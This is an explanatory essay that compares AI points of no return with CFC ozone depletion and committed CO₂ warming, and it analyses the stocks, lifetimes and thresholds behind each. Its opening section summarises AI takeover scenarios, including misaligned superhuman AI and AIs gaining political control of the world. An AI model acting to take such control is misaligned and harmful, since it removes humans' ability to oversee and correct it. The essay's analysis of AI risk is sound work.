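# Committed damage, long-lived pollutants and tipping points as models for irreversible change from AI

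## How climate and ozone science came to be used in arguments about AI

A point of no return is the time after which a given actor, with given means, can no longer prevent or undo an outcome. People who worry about advanced artificial intelligence (AI) use the phrase for the moment after which it would be too late to make AI safe, and some explain it with ideas from environmental science. Chlorofluorocarbons, gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, kept destroying ozone in the upper atmosphere after governments banned them. Carbon dioxide keeps the planet warm long after it is emitted. Some ice sheets may have a threshold past which they keep shrinking by themselves. If AI resembles any of these, waiting until the harm is visible could be a serious mistake.

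The link is explicit in *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*, a short post by Daniel Kokotajlo published in October 2020 on the website of the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organisation. Kokotajlo argues that, for people planning careers in AI safety, the day AI systems gain political control of the world matters less than an earlier date, when people working to reduce the risk "lose the ability to significantly reduce AI risk". If AIs take control in ten years but this ability runs out in five, someone who begins eight years of training today will finish two years before the takeover, but three years too late to significantly reduce the risk.

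Kokotajlo gives three examples of how this could happen. In the first, a group has built and contained an AI more capable than any human, but nobody knows how to make it pursue the goals its makers intend. Other groups will soon build and release their own, and there is no time to convince them of the danger. The conquest itself might take years. In the second, weaker AI systems have spread through the economy and earn so much money that political opposition blocks any attempt to slow down. In the third, which doesn't require very capable AI, persuasion tools have made public debate so tribal that neither governments nor AI projects will take the risk seriously.

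Kokotajlo quotes the philosopher Toby Ord for support. In the quoted interview, 80,000 Hours' *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*, Ord was explaining his estimate of a one in six chance that humanity fails to get through this century with its potential intact. The estimate covers several dangers, including AI (one in ten) and climate change (one in a thousand). Ord defines an existential catastrophe as happening when humanity loses its potential, so he counts the century as lost once the last chance has gone, even if nobody has died yet. His model is climate change, whose effects arrive so late that humanity could pass "the point of no return" well before the worst of them. The borrowing began modestly, since Ord used climate to illustrate how to date a catastrophe and did not claim that AI behaves like the climate.

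### Why the last day for action can come early

The last chance to prevent a harm can come before the harm itself for two reasons. One is that a physical system responds slowly. A gas stays in the atmosphere or an ocean takes centuries to warm through, so the effects of a decision arrive long after it. The other is that people lose the means to act. In Kokotajlo's examples, a particular group of people has lost the knowledge, time or political support it would need, and no slow physical process is involved.

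Ord's second illustration, an asteroid on course for Earth, combines the two. The asteroid is years away, but a mission to deflect it must leave early. Ord also lists deadlines for starting to stockpile food and for beginning a programme to develop food substitutes. A point of no return always depends on the means of intervention, for AI as well as for asteroids. While writing his book, Ord was surprised to learn that none of the deflection methods under discussion would work on asteroids big enough to threaten an existential catastrophe, since an asteroid ten kilometres wide has a thousand times the mass of one that is one kilometre wide. Asteroids that big can't be deflected unless somebody invents a stronger method, but the deadline for stockpiling food may still be far off.

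The date also depends on the actor. Kokotajlo's "we" is a small community of risk reducers, and a government might still be able to act after that community has lost its influence. The post's definition is also less settled than its title suggests. At the start, the date is the day when the ability to reduce risk significantly is gone. By the end, it is the day when "we" have significantly less influence than before. A group that has lost half its influence meets the second definition but perhaps not the first. Kokotajlo adds that the loss might be gradual and might have begun years ago, in which case there is no single day when it happens.

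### Five concepts from the physical sciences

A stock is the amount of something present, and a flow is the rate at which something adds to it or takes from it. The water in a bath is a stock, and the tap and the drain are flows. Closing the tap stops the level rising, but only the drain brings it down. *Annex VII* (2021), the glossary of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, defines the turnover time of a gas as the stock divided by the total rate of removal, or T = M/S, where M is the stock and S is the removal rate. A bath that holds 100 litres and drains at 10 litres a minute has a turnover time of ten minutes. If a blockage slows the drain to one litre a minute, the turnover time is 100 minutes, whether the tap is open or closed.

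A commitment is future change that follows from past actions, given a stated assumption about what stops now and what stays fixed. Suppose a joint of meat has been in a hot oven for half an hour. If the cook leaves the oven at the same setting, the middle of the joint will keep warming until it approaches the oven's temperature. If the cook turns the oven off, the middle will warm a little more and then cool. Both are commitments, but their different assumptions lead to very different temperatures. The IPCC has separate entries for the two climate versions, one that holds the atmosphere's composition fixed and one that sets emissions to zero.

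A threshold is a value past which a system behaves differently. Someone leaning back in a chair will rock forward again unless they pass the balance point, after which they will fall without any further push. In an interview with the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, the climate scientist David Armstrong McKay similarly defined a tipping point as the point past which change in a system sustains itself, often but not necessarily abruptly or irreversibly, though researchers dispute the definition. According to Armstrong McKay, Malcolm Gladwell's 2000 bestseller popularised the phrase, climate scientists picked it up around 2004 and 2005, and it properly entered their literature with a 2008 paper led by Tim Lenton.

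Hysteresis means that undoing a change requires going back further than the point at which the change began. A thermostat may switch the heating on when a room cools to 18 degrees and off only when the room reaches 21. At 19 degrees the heating could be on or off, depending on which of those two temperatures the room reached last. A system with a threshold may have a lot of hysteresis or very little, so evidence of a threshold is not enough to show hysteresis.

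"Irreversible" is the most ambiguous of these words. The IPCC calls a changed state irreversible on a given time scale if recovery "due to natural processes" takes substantially longer than the time scale of interest. Suppose that a council fells an eighty-year-old oak. The loss is irreversible for a resident who hopes to sit in its shade again, but not for a forester who plans over three centuries. The IPCC's previous assessment instead compared the recovery time with the time the system took to reach the changed state, as The World's *The climate word of the day is 'irreversible'* (2014) reported. By that test the loss is irreversible for everybody, because an oak that takes eighty years to regrow can be felled in an afternoon.

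Both versions leave out what people might do to speed recovery, such as planting a half-grown tree. In climate science, this exclusion keeps the physics separate from guesses about future technology, but it does not carry over well to AI. Almost any recovery from a change caused by AI would require people to act, so a definition that counts only natural recovery would make nearly every such change irreversible. A usable definition for AI has to specify both a period and the means of recovery, and call a change irreversible if nobody can recover from it within that period by those means.

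The IPCC does consider actors' options when it defines the limits of adaptation to climate change. Its *Annex I Glossary* separates hard limits, where no action could avoid an intolerable risk, from soft limits, where options may exist but are not currently available. Kokotajlo's three examples look like soft limits, because a method of alignment might exist that nobody has found yet, and political opposition can weaken.

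Environmental scientists often use "irreversible" without defining it. *The concepts of irreversibility and reversibility in research on anthropogenic environmental changes* reviews how scientific articles use these terms and reports that 74.7% of the articles that relied on them in substance gave no explicit definition. A writer on AI who takes "irreversible" from this literature may be taking a word without a fixed meaning.

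### Three claims inside "too late"

The phrase "too late" can refer to persistence, commitment or a crossed threshold, and a household in debt illustrates all three. Persistence means that past harm remains, as when the household stops spending but still owes the balance until somebody pays it off. Commitment means that more harm is on its way, as when the household has signed for furniture on instalments and the bills will keep arriving whatever it does this month. The household has crossed a threshold if the interest has grown larger than its whole income, so that the debt rises every month even without new spending.

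Persistence, committed damage and tipping points can each occur without the others, and they call for different responses. A persistent pollutant has to be removed, much as a debt has to be repaid. Committed damage can be planned for, as a household can budget for bills it knows are coming. A household whose interest exceeds its income has passed a tipping point. Spending less won't be enough, so it needs better terms or outside help, and the time to act was before it reached that point. Saying only that it is "too late" doesn't distinguish between these situations.

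Climate writers themselves fail to distinguish the three claims. The climate scientist James Hansen (2026), in *Runaway Climate*, describes a climate "pushed beyond the point of no return", with consequences "locked in, impossible to avoid". The first phrase suggests a threshold and the second a commitment. Combining them may do little harm in a book for general readers, but when someone applies the combined claims to AI, evidence for one seems to support all three. Dahlgren, in *Is AI safety the new climate change?*, for instance, compares the technological singularity, the point at which AIs begin to improve themselves and progress takes off, with the temperature thresholds of climate science, and describes both as points of no return. Self-improvement would feed on itself, as a climate system past a tipping point does, but that does not establish whether people could still stop it.

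### What makes an analogy good

These are arguments by analogy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013), by Paul Bartha, describes their basic form. Someone notes that a source, which people understand fairly well, resembles a target, which they understand less well, and concludes that the target probably or plausibly shares some further feature of the source. Here ozone or climate is the source and AI is the target.

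Bartha shows that an argument from analogy can't be judged by counting similarities, because an extra similarity can make the conclusion weaker. Researchers have found microbes in frozen Antarctic lakes, which gives some reason to think that simple life could exist on Mars. Mars is very cold today but was probably warmer billions of years ago, and so less like Antarctica. Yet the microbes support life on ancient Mars more strongly than life on present-day Mars, because cold works against life.

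The philosopher Mary Hesse distinguished horizontal relations, the similarities between source and target, from vertical relations, which connect features within each. In her view, a good argument from analogy needs a causal vertical relation in the source and no compelling reason to deny that the same kind of relation holds in the target. The two must also not differ in any essential respect. Physicists long modelled heat conduction on fluid flow, but the analogy became unacceptable by Hesse's standard when they found that heat, unlike a fluid, is not conserved.

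Bartha thinks that Hesse's causal condition is partly right but too strict. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with electricity in the laboratory and guessed that lightning, too, would be drawn to metal points. He knew of no causal link between those properties and the attraction to points, but his guess was still reasonable, and he proposed to test it by experiment. Bartha instead requires a clear connection in the source between the known similarities and the feature in question, and reason to think that the same kind of connection could hold in the target, with no critical difference that would prevent it. Guesses about AI's future are harder to test as Franklin proposed, because nobody can reproduce that future in an experiment beforehand.

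*Governing the unprecedented*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cites the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty against ozone-depleting gases, which governments negotiated within two years of scientists accepting the evidence of ozone depletion. The post concludes that people should act on AI before it crosses any thresholds, because nobody can forecast what the next systems will do. Early action on ozone worked because governments knew which gases to restrict, and ending their manufacture cut off the flow into the atmosphere. The argument applies to AI only to the extent that AI has a similar cause of harm that governments can identify and restrict. Otherwise, the treaty is an encouraging precedent for international cooperation but provides little evidence about what a restriction on AI would achieve.

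An analogy can be useful even when it proves little. Bartha notes that many analogies are meant only to get an idea taken seriously, as Darwin's comparison of natural selection with the breeding of domestic animals was. But a misleading analogy can become entrenched and shape the research that ought to test it. In *Calling the Odds on Doomsday*, the environmental campaigner Jonathon Porritt asks whether the climate scientists' vocabulary has an analogy in AI, and answers only "Sort of."

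Five questions follow from all this, and they apply to the physical cases as much as to AI.

1. What quantity persists? Tonnes of a gas are easy to name. For AI the candidates include copies of a model and the number of developers who can build one, and a claim about persistence that names no quantity is hard to check.
2. What removes it, and how fast? Slow removal is the causal relation behind the lasting harm from ozone-depleting gases, so it is the relation that has to reappear in the target.
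3. What does the speaker assume will stop? The amount of change still to come depends on whether everything stops today or merely stops growing.
4. Is there a threshold, and on what evidence? *Notes from the other existential risk*, written from the climate side for people in AI safety, warns against copying the climate movement's long debate over temperature limits: "We built a cliff that wasn't there".
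5. Does the concept change a prediction or a decision? Kokotajlo's does, since it tells someone with a long career plan to choose a shorter one. If the forecast and the advice would be the same without the climate vocabulary, the vocabulary is only lending them authority.

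## Chlorofluorocarbons: ozone loss that continued after the ban

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are a good first case for the five questions because scientists can answer most of them with measurements. CFCs are synthetic gases that contain carbon, chlorine and fluorine, and manufacturers once used them in refrigerators, air conditioners, spray cans and insulating foam. In the stratosphere, the layer of the atmosphere above the weather, they destroy ozone, a form of oxygen with three atoms per molecule. Most of the ozone layer lies between 15 and 30 kilometres up, where it absorbs ultraviolet radiation that can cause skin cancer and cataracts and damage crops.

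The Montreal Protocol has banned the production of CFCs for most uses worldwide since 2010. The Ozone Secretariat, the United Nations office that administers the treaty, says 99.5% of all ozone-depleting substances have been phased out. Yet the ozone hole, a region of very low ozone that opens over Antarctica each spring, grew larger than North America in September 2026, reaching 27.1 million square kilometres according to the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA, 2026).

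### From refrigerator to stratosphere

CFCs do lasting harm because they hardly react with anything in the lower atmosphere. This also made them useful in refrigerators, which need a fluid that won't burn, corrode the pipes or poison the household. Rain washes many pollutants out of the air within days, and some break down by reacting with other gases. CFCs barely dissolve in rain and hardly react with those gases, and the ozone layer shields them from the ultraviolet light that would break them apart. They stay in the air long enough for winds to mix them around the world and, over several years, carry them into the stratosphere.

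Higher up, there is less ozone overhead to block ultraviolet light, which becomes strong enough to split a CFC molecule. CFC-11, one of the commonest, has one carbon atom, one fluorine atom and three chlorine atoms. Ultraviolet light knocks off one of the chlorine atoms:

CFCl₃ + ultraviolet light → CFCl₂ + Cl

The loose chlorine atom then destroys ozone in two steps:

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

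A chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule, leaving ordinary oxygen. A single oxygen atom then pulls the captured atom away, and the chlorine can react with ozone again. Chlorine is therefore a catalyst, which means it speeds up the reaction without being used up. One chlorine atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules before it forms a more stable compound, such as hydrogen chloride, which eventually sinks into the lower atmosphere, where rain removes it.

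Most of the chlorine that CFCs release is usually held in these stable compounds, which do not destroy ozone. Over Antarctica, however, a ring of strong winds called the polar vortex encircles the continent in winter and keeps the air inside so cold that clouds form in the stratosphere. Reactions on the cloud particles convert the stable compounds into forms that sunlight can split. When the sun returns in spring, it frees the chlorine, and ozone falls within weeks. Single oxygen atoms are scarce at that height, so most of the destruction follows a different cycle, in which two ClO molecules join and sunlight breaks up the pair. This cycle does not use up the chlorine either. The hole closes when the vortex breaks up and air rich in ozone flows in.

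Sunlight also constantly makes new ozone from ordinary oxygen, so the ozone layer would recover within a few years if all the chlorine vanished. Recovery will take decades because the chlorine will take that long to leave the atmosphere, and much of it is still inside CFC molecules that have not yet broken up.

### How long the gas remains

Only a small part of the world's air rises each year to the height where ultraviolet light can split CFCs, so their removal is slow. It is also roughly proportional to the amount present: if the air held twice as much CFC-11, twice as much would reach that height and break up. This gives a simple equation for the stock:

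dC/dt = E − C/τ

Here C is the amount of the gas in the atmosphere in tonnes, t is time in years, E is emissions in tonnes a year and τ is the atmospheric lifetime, or turnover time. The left-hand side is the rate at which the stock changes, and C/τ is the rate of removal. If emissions stop, E is zero and the solution is

C(t) = C₀e^(−t/τ)

where C₀ is the amount present when emissions stopped. After one lifetime, e⁻¹ of the gas remains, or about 37%.

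CFC-11 molecules last about 52 years in the air on average, and those of CFC-12, the other main CFC, about 102 years. Because these lifetimes are averages, some of the gas remains after that time. Fifty years after emissions stop, 38% of the CFC-11 (e^(−50/52)) and 61% of the CFC-12 (e^(−50/102)) are still in the air. After a century, 15% of the CFC-11 and 38% of the CFC-12 remain. Carbon dioxide has no single lifetime, because several processes remove it at very different speeds.

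Under the same equation, if emissions are held constant rather than banned, the stock moves towards E × τ, the level at which removal equals emissions. *Delay in recovery of the Antarctic ozone hole from unexpected CFC-11 emissions*, a modelling study discussed below, includes a scenario in which CFC-11 emissions stay at 67,000 tonnes a year. With a 52-year lifetime, that would sustain about 3.5 million tonnes in the atmosphere for as long as the emissions lasted.

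### Old equipment goes on leaking

CFC emissions continue after a ban on production because existing products still contain CFCs, in stores known as banks. A refrigerator from 1985 may hold its CFCs until somebody scraps it, and insulating foam in a wall may release them over decades. *Bayesian modeling of HFC production pipeline suggests growth in unreported CFC by-product* notes that equipment and foam from before 2010 are still a source of CFC emissions.

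Suppose that the bank holds B tonnes and leaks a fixed fraction k of its contents each year. After production stops, two equations describe what happens:

dB/dt = −kB

dC/dt = kB − C/τ

The bank drains into the atmosphere, and the atmosphere drains through the slow destruction of the gas. If the bank held B₀ tonnes when production stopped, the amount in the air is

C(t) = C₀e^(−t/τ) + B₀ × [k/(k − 1/τ)] × (e^(−t/τ) − e^(−kt))

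The first term is the gas that was already in the air. The second is the gas that has since leaked out and not yet broken down. The table shows the effect for a hypothetical bank of CFC-11 that holds a quarter as much as the atmosphere and leaks 3% of its contents a year.

| Years after production stops | CFC-12, no bank | CFC-11, no bank | CFC-11, with the bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 78% | 62% | 72% |
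| 50 | 61% | 38% | 49% |
| 100 | 38% | 15% | 21% |

*Amount in the atmosphere as a share of the amount there when production stopped.*

With the bank, CFC-11 takes about 66 years to fall to 38%, 16 years longer than without it. If the bank held more than about 64% as much CFC-11 as the atmosphere, it would at first leak faster than the atmosphere could destroy the gas, and the amount in the air would keep rising after the ban.

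Nobody has a practical way to remove CFCs from the stratosphere, but people can still recover some of the CFCs in banks. A government can pay to collect old refrigerators and destroy the gas inside them. In November 2026 the treaty's members approved another method of destruction, the steam plasma arc, for concentrated sources of CFCs. Gas in foam is harder to collect because it is spread thinly through many buildings. The amount of future damage a society has committed itself to therefore depends on whether it treats the leakage as inevitable.

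### The CFC-11 that nobody reported

The same equation, turned round, can catch somebody who breaks the ban:

E = dC/dt + C/τ

Scientists can estimate total emissions of a gas from its concentration in the air and how fast that concentration is changing, without relying on what governments report. With no emissions, the amount of CFC-11 in the air would fall by 1/52, or about 1.9%, a year. A slower fall means that emissions are continuing. Banks account for part of these emissions, but banks shrink over time, so their emissions should shrink too.

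In 2018 Stephen Montzka of NOAA and colleagues reported in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* that the decline in atmospheric CFC-11 had slowed by about half after 2012. Using air measurements from a network of remote stations, they calculated that annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or a quarter, while governments were reporting almost no production. Old foam could have begun to leak faster, but the rise was large enough that the team suspected new production.

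Remote stations can measure the global total but are poor at finding a source. In *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations* (2019), Matthew Rigby and colleagues used stations in South Korea and Japan, which are often downwind of China, to trace at least 40 to 60% of the global increase to eastern China. According to NOAA (2022), the discovery led to both scientific investigations and policy responses. By 2019, global emissions had fallen back to about their level before the rise.

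How much harm this did depends on what the factories were making. *Delay in recovery of the Antarctic ozone hole from unexpected CFC-11 emissions* compared simulations of the ozone layer with and without the extra gas, and found that its effect so far had probably been very small. If manufacturers had used the CFC-11 as a solvent, which evaporates at once, the eventual effect might also be small. If they had used it to make foam, they must have produced about six times as much as the extra emissions, and most of it was still in the foam. Even if production then ended steadily over ten years, the ozone hole would recover about two years later than it would have without the extra gas. The measurements detected the extra emissions quickly, but they couldn't show how much gas was still stored in new foam.

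Legal emissions may matter more. The treaty exempts ozone-depleting substances used as feedstocks, the raw materials for other chemicals, because negotiators expected production to decline and only about 0.5% to escape. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) describes an April 2026 study in *Nature Communications* which found that feedstock use instead rose by 163% between 2000 and 2024, and that about 3.6% escapes. These figures imply emissions about nineteen times as high as if feedstock use had stayed at its 2000 level and 0.5% had escaped. The study estimates that emissions at current rates could delay ozone recovery in the middle latitudes by seven years, with a range of six to eleven.

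Both cases depended on measurements of the air. In November 2026, the treaty's members failed to agree on arrangements for new monitoring stations in regions that have few, according to the Ozone Secretariat.

### The ozone hole since the peak

Chlorine from long-lived gases peaked in the lower atmosphere around 1993, but not until around 2000 in the Antarctic stratosphere, because air takes years to get there. The World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* reports that the level of ozone-depleting substances in the Antarctic stratosphere has fallen since that peak about a third of the way back to where it was before the ozone hole.

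The hole itself has been much less steady. In 2025 it was the fifth smallest since 1992, with an average area of 18.7 million square kilometres in the peak season, and began to break up nearly three weeks early, according to NASA (2025), the US space agency. In 2026 the average was 25 million square kilometres, the seventh largest in 48 years of records. Chlorine levels barely changed between the two years, and the difference came from the weather. In August and September 2026 the large atmospheric waves that normally disturb the polar vortex were unusually weak, so the vortex stayed large and more of the air was cold enough for ozone destruction.

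Paul Newman, who long led NASA's ozone research, estimates that the 2026 hole would have been 1 to 2 million square miles (about 2.6 to 5.2 million square kilometres) larger if chlorine and the other ozone-depleting substances were still at their 2000 peak. The hole's area differed by 6.3 million square kilometres between 2025 and 2026, so the weather changed it more in one year than falling chlorine had in a quarter of a century. The size of the hole in a single year is therefore poor evidence for or against recovery. WMO's *Ozone and UV Bulletin* (2025) attributes most year-to-year differences in ozone generally to changes in air movement, which can hide the long-term trend. Newman puts more weight on the timing of the hole, which has been forming later in the season in recent years.

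In its 2022 assessment, WMO projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by around 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 in the rest of the world if current policies continued. NOAA's page for the next edition, *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026), lists an executive summary and gives the end of 2026 for the full report. The Pulse of NH's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026) gives a later recovery date for the Antarctic, in the 2070s.

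These forecasts count ozone as recovered when it returns to its 1980 level. The air already contained a lot of CFCs in 1980, so ozone can recover by this measure before the CFCs are gone. Of the CFC-12 in the atmosphere in 2000, about 52% would remain in 2066 even if nobody had emitted any more. A stricter benchmark, such as the 1950 level, would put recovery much later.

The recovery date also depends on what is measured. In the feedstock study, the seven-year delay pushes recovery in the middle latitudes to about 2073, which implies 2066 without the delay. WMO expects those latitudes to recover by around 2040, probably because it dates recovery by the amount of ozone, while the study uses the amount of chlorine and bromine. Rising carbon dioxide cools the upper stratosphere and slows the reactions that destroy ozone there, so ozone can return to its 1980 level before chlorine does. The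 study's seven years should not be added to WMO's date of 2040.

### What would have happened without controls

Researchers use the term "world avoided" for simulations of an atmosphere in which nobody restricted CFCs. Newman and colleagues ran one for *What would have happened to the ozone layer if chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) had not been regulated?* (2009), assuming that production of ozone-depleting substances would grow by 3% a year. In their model, global ozone fell 17% below its 1980 level by 2020 and 67% below it by 2065. By 2060, summer levels of sunburn-causing radiation in the northern middle latitudes had more than doubled.

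Some of the loss was sudden. In the model, ozone in the tropical lower stratosphere stayed about constant until 2053, then fell almost to zero within five years, because the air there had become cold enough for the kind of chemistry that now happens over Antarctica. Monitoring tropical ozone would have given little warning of the collapse.

Uncontrolled CFC emissions would also have warmed the climate, because CFCs are greenhouse gases thousands of times stronger than carbon dioxide, tonne for tonne, and because ultraviolet radiation harms plants, which then absorb less carbon dioxide. *How the Montreal Protocol Put the Stratospheric Ozone Layer on the Path* (2025) argues that the treaty delayed climate tipping points by limiting both effects. Paul Young and colleagues estimated the effect of plant damage in *The Montreal Protocol protects the terrestrial carbon sink* (2021). In their simulation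 without controls, plants and soils held 325 to 690 billion tonnes less carbon by the end of the century, and the extra carbon dioxide in the air added 0.5 to 1 degree of warming.

These studies compare the actual policy with uninterrupted growth in CFC use, an extreme alternative. As sunburn and crop losses mounted, some governments and companies would surely have abandoned CFCs without a treaty. *How the Montreal Protocol Put the Stratospheric Ozone Layer on the Path* gives some credit to citizens and business leaders. The simulations are therefore better evidence of how much harm CFCs could do than of how much harm the treaty prevented.

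### A threshold without a point of no return

The ozone hole did involve a threshold. According to *Towards defining an environmental investment universe within planetary boundaries*, ozone-depleting substances had crossed it by the early 1980s, when their concentrations became high enough to set off the reactions on Antarctic clouds. But the loss doesn't sustain itself. Destroying ozone neither produces more chlorine nor stops the atmosphere from removing it, so the annual hole should disappear as chlorine falls. There is little sign of hysteresis, and nobody expects the hole to persist until chlorine is far below the level at which the hole appeared.

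"Committed damage" has an exact meaning for CFCs because scientists can measure the stock, know what removes it and how fast, and can relate the average harm over many years to the amount that remains. Given the size of the banks and an assumption about future emissions, they can calculate roughly how much chlorine there will be in 2050. WMO's recovery dates describe committed damage in this sense, assuming governments keep to current policies.

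No available method can restore the ozone layer within ten years, so over that period the damage is irreversible. Over a century, the layer should recover on its own if the controls stay in place. Some of the harm is permanent, since the recovery won't bring back people who have died of skin cancer. If governments had imposed the same ban ten years later, more people would have suffered permanent harm, but the gas would still have broken up and the ozone would have returned, only later.

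## Carbon dioxide: how much warming is already committed

The effects of past emissions are harder to forecast for carbon dioxide (CO₂) than for CFCs, because CO₂ has no single lifetime and the temperature takes centuries to respond fully to the amount in the air. News reports often describe future warming as "locked in" or "in the pipeline", as though past emissions had already settled it. Climate scientists have used "committed warming" for at least three different forecasts, which range from about zero to most of a degree.

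### Three meanings of committed warming

Committed warming can mean the warming that would follow if greenhouse gas concentrations stayed where they are now. These gases make the Earth absorb more energy from the sun than it sends back to space, and over 90% of the surplus goes into the oceans. The surface would therefore keep warming until the oceans had warmed enough for the two energy flows to balance. Gavin Schmidt (2010), in *Climate change commitments*, a post on the climate scientists' blog RealClimate, put this warming at 0.3 to 0.8°C over the 21st century if the atmosphere's composition stayed as it was in 2000.

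But CO₂ concentrations stay constant only if people keep emitting, because land and ocean continually absorb CO₂. According to Schmidt, holding concentrations steady would take an immediate 60 to 70% cut in emissions, with further cuts later. The rest would continue, so part of this "committed" warming comes from future emissions.

Researchers used this odd scenario because, until the mid-2000s, many climate models did not simulate the carbon cycle, the movement of carbon between air, land and sea. Those models could not calculate how much CO₂ a given amount of emissions would leave in the air, so modellers had to choose the concentration themselves (Hausfather 2021, *Will global warming 'stop' as soon as net-zero emissions are reached?*).

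The second meaning is the zero emissions commitment, the change in global temperature after human CO₂ emissions reach zero. In a 2010 letter to *Nature Geoscience*, Damon Matthews and Andrew Weaver argued that the commitment from past emissions should be calculated with future emissions set to zero. Hausfather's best estimate of this temperature change is about 0°C for the century after emissions stop, give or take 0.3°C.

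The third meaning is the warming that would follow if people ran every existing power plant, factory and vehicle to the end of its working life but built no more that burn fossil fuels. *Climate Change 2022*, the IPCC's report on cutting emissions, estimates that existing fossil fuel infrastructure would emit about 660 billion tonnes of CO₂ from 2018 onwards (range 460 to 890 billion) if it were used as it had been in the past. Warming is roughly proportional to the total CO₂ people have emitted, and Hausfather gives about 2°C for 3,667 billion tonnes. At that ratio, existing infrastructure would add about 0.4°C.

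The answer depends heavily on how long the equipment lasts. In a comment under Schmidt's post, reader Tom Fiddaman proposed a version in which emissions decay as equipment wears out, with a lifetime of 15 to 50 years. In that version, total future emissions are the starting rate multiplied by the lifetime. If emissions start at 37 billion tonnes a year, roughly today's rate, they total 555 to 1,850 billion tonnes, enough for 0.3 to 1°C of further warming. The IPCC's estimate corresponds to a lifetime of about 18 years.

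| Assumption about the future | What people go on emitting | Further warming |
|---|---|---|
| Concentrations stay constant | 30 to 40% of current emissions at first, then less | 0.3 to 0.8°C over the 21st century (Schmidt) |
| CO₂ emissions stop | No CO₂ | About 0°C, give or take 0.3°C, over a century (Hausfather) |
| Existing infrastructure runs to the end of its life | About 660 billion tonnes of CO₂ in total | About 0.4°C (from the IPCC's total and Hausfather's ratio) |

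The three estimates start from different years, so small differences between them mean little. The difference between the first two rows still matters, because quoting the first as the result of stopping emissions introduces an error of up to 0.8°C.

### Why the temperature roughly levels off

When emissions stop, the ocean has not finished warming in response to the warmer air. As the water warms, it takes up less heat, so more of the surplus energy stays at the surface and warms it. Meanwhile, land and ocean keep absorbing CO₂ already emitted, quickly at first and then more slowly. As the concentration falls, the air traps less heat, which cools the surface. The warming and cooling are about the same size, so the zero emissions commitment is near zero.

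*Decomposition of the Zero Emissions Commitment into thermal warming pipeline and carbon*, a May 2026 preprint by Sanderson, Sandstad and colleagues, estimated the two effects separately. It used ten Earth system models, which are large computer simulations of the climate and the carbon cycle together. In each simulation, people emit 10 billion tonnes of carbon a year (about 37 billion tonnes of CO₂) for a century and then stop at once. The team fitted a much simpler model to each simulation's results and used its equations to split the temperature change into a part due to the ocean and a part due to carbon uptake.

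Over the first century or so, the ocean's part is approximately

warming from the ocean = T₀ × (1/r − 1) × t/D

Here T₀ is the warming when emissions stop, r is the share of the eventual warming at that time's carbon dioxide concentration that has already happened, t is the number of years since emissions stopped, and D is the time the deep ocean takes to adjust. Suppose T₀ is 1.7°C, r is 60% and D is 440 years. If the concentration never fell, the world would eventually warm by another 1.1°C, but by only about 0.13°C in the first 50 years.

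The cooling part depends on how fast CO₂ leaves the air. A single lifetime is enough to describe the decay of a CFC, but Sanderson and colleagues need three, plus a portion that never leaves:

share of CO₂ remaining = a₀ + a₁e^(−t/τ₁) + a₂e^(−t/τ₂) + a₃e^(−t/τ₃)

The shares a₀ to a₃ add up to one. The first lifetime, τ₁, is typically 3 to 15 years and roughly represents uptake by the ocean surface. The second is 15 to 60 years, for land and the upper ocean, and the third is 100 to 400 years, for the deep ocean. The a₀ share is permanent in the model, though the simulations are too short to distinguish a permanent share from a very slow one. Hausfather writes that in reality some of the CO₂ will still be in the air in tens of thousands of years.

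In the fifty years after emissions stop, the ocean adds an average of 0.22°C of warming across the ten models and carbon uptake removes 0.23°C, for an average net cooling of 0.01°C. After a century, both effects are larger (+0.34°C and −0.36°C) but still nearly cancel.

The models vary widely around the average. The 5th to 95th percentile range for the net change at 50 years is −0.21 to +0.25°C. In the best fits, eight of the ten models cool slightly and two warm, one of them by 0.33°C. Estimates of the ocean's warming vary about twice as much as estimates of the carbon cooling, so better measurements of how the ocean takes up heat would narrow the range most.

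It isn't clear whether the two effects cancel for a reason. Hausfather attributes the cancellation to chance. Sanderson and colleagues suggest the cause may be partly physical, because the same ocean circulation carries both heat and carbon downwards. Their results offer little support for this, since models with stronger ocean warming do not tend to have stronger carbon cooling. But their simple model treats the two processes as almost independent, so it may not capture a connection between them. If the balance is largely a coincidence, there is less reason to expect it to hold in a much hotter world.

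The preprint also shows that one large scientific dispute has little effect on estimates of warming after emissions stop. Researchers disagree about r because recent warming may understate how much the planet will eventually warm. If r were 0.1 lower, the commitment at constant concentrations would rise by about 0.5°C, but the zero emissions commitment at 50 years would rise by only about 0.05°C. Most of the extra heat would take centuries to reach the surface, and the concentration would be falling in the meantime.

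### What the reviewers found

Two anonymous referees reviewed the preprint *Decomposition of the Zero Emissions Commitment* on its public discussion page in July and August 2026. Both thought well of it, and their objections were mostly about clarity. One found the manuscript long and repetitive and had to read all of it before the abstract made sense. Both were confused by the treatment of "efficacy", a parameter for how the pattern of ocean warming changes the heat that escapes to space.

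The first referee noticed that the preprint gave two incompatible ranges for the parameter that describes how warming weakens the absorption of carbon. Sanderson replied that one range was an old placeholder. While checking, the team also found that the fits for four of the ten models had reached the highest value the team allowed. They raised the limit and refitted all ten, and the near-cancellation remained.

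The replies weaken some of the preprint's other results. The team had kept only the ten best-scoring fits for each model, which made every range too narrow, and now keeps fifty chosen at random. Sanderson also concedes that the simple model is a poor guide to individual models. Its typical error at 50 years is about 0.10°C, almost as large as the differences between the models. For one of them it gave +0.19°C where the full simulation gave −0.06°C. The count of eight cooling models and two warming ones is therefore not very reliable, but the average near zero is reliable. The earlier comparison of Earth system models that Hausfather describes also found an average close to zero (−0.03°C).

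### Stopping later, and stopping other gases

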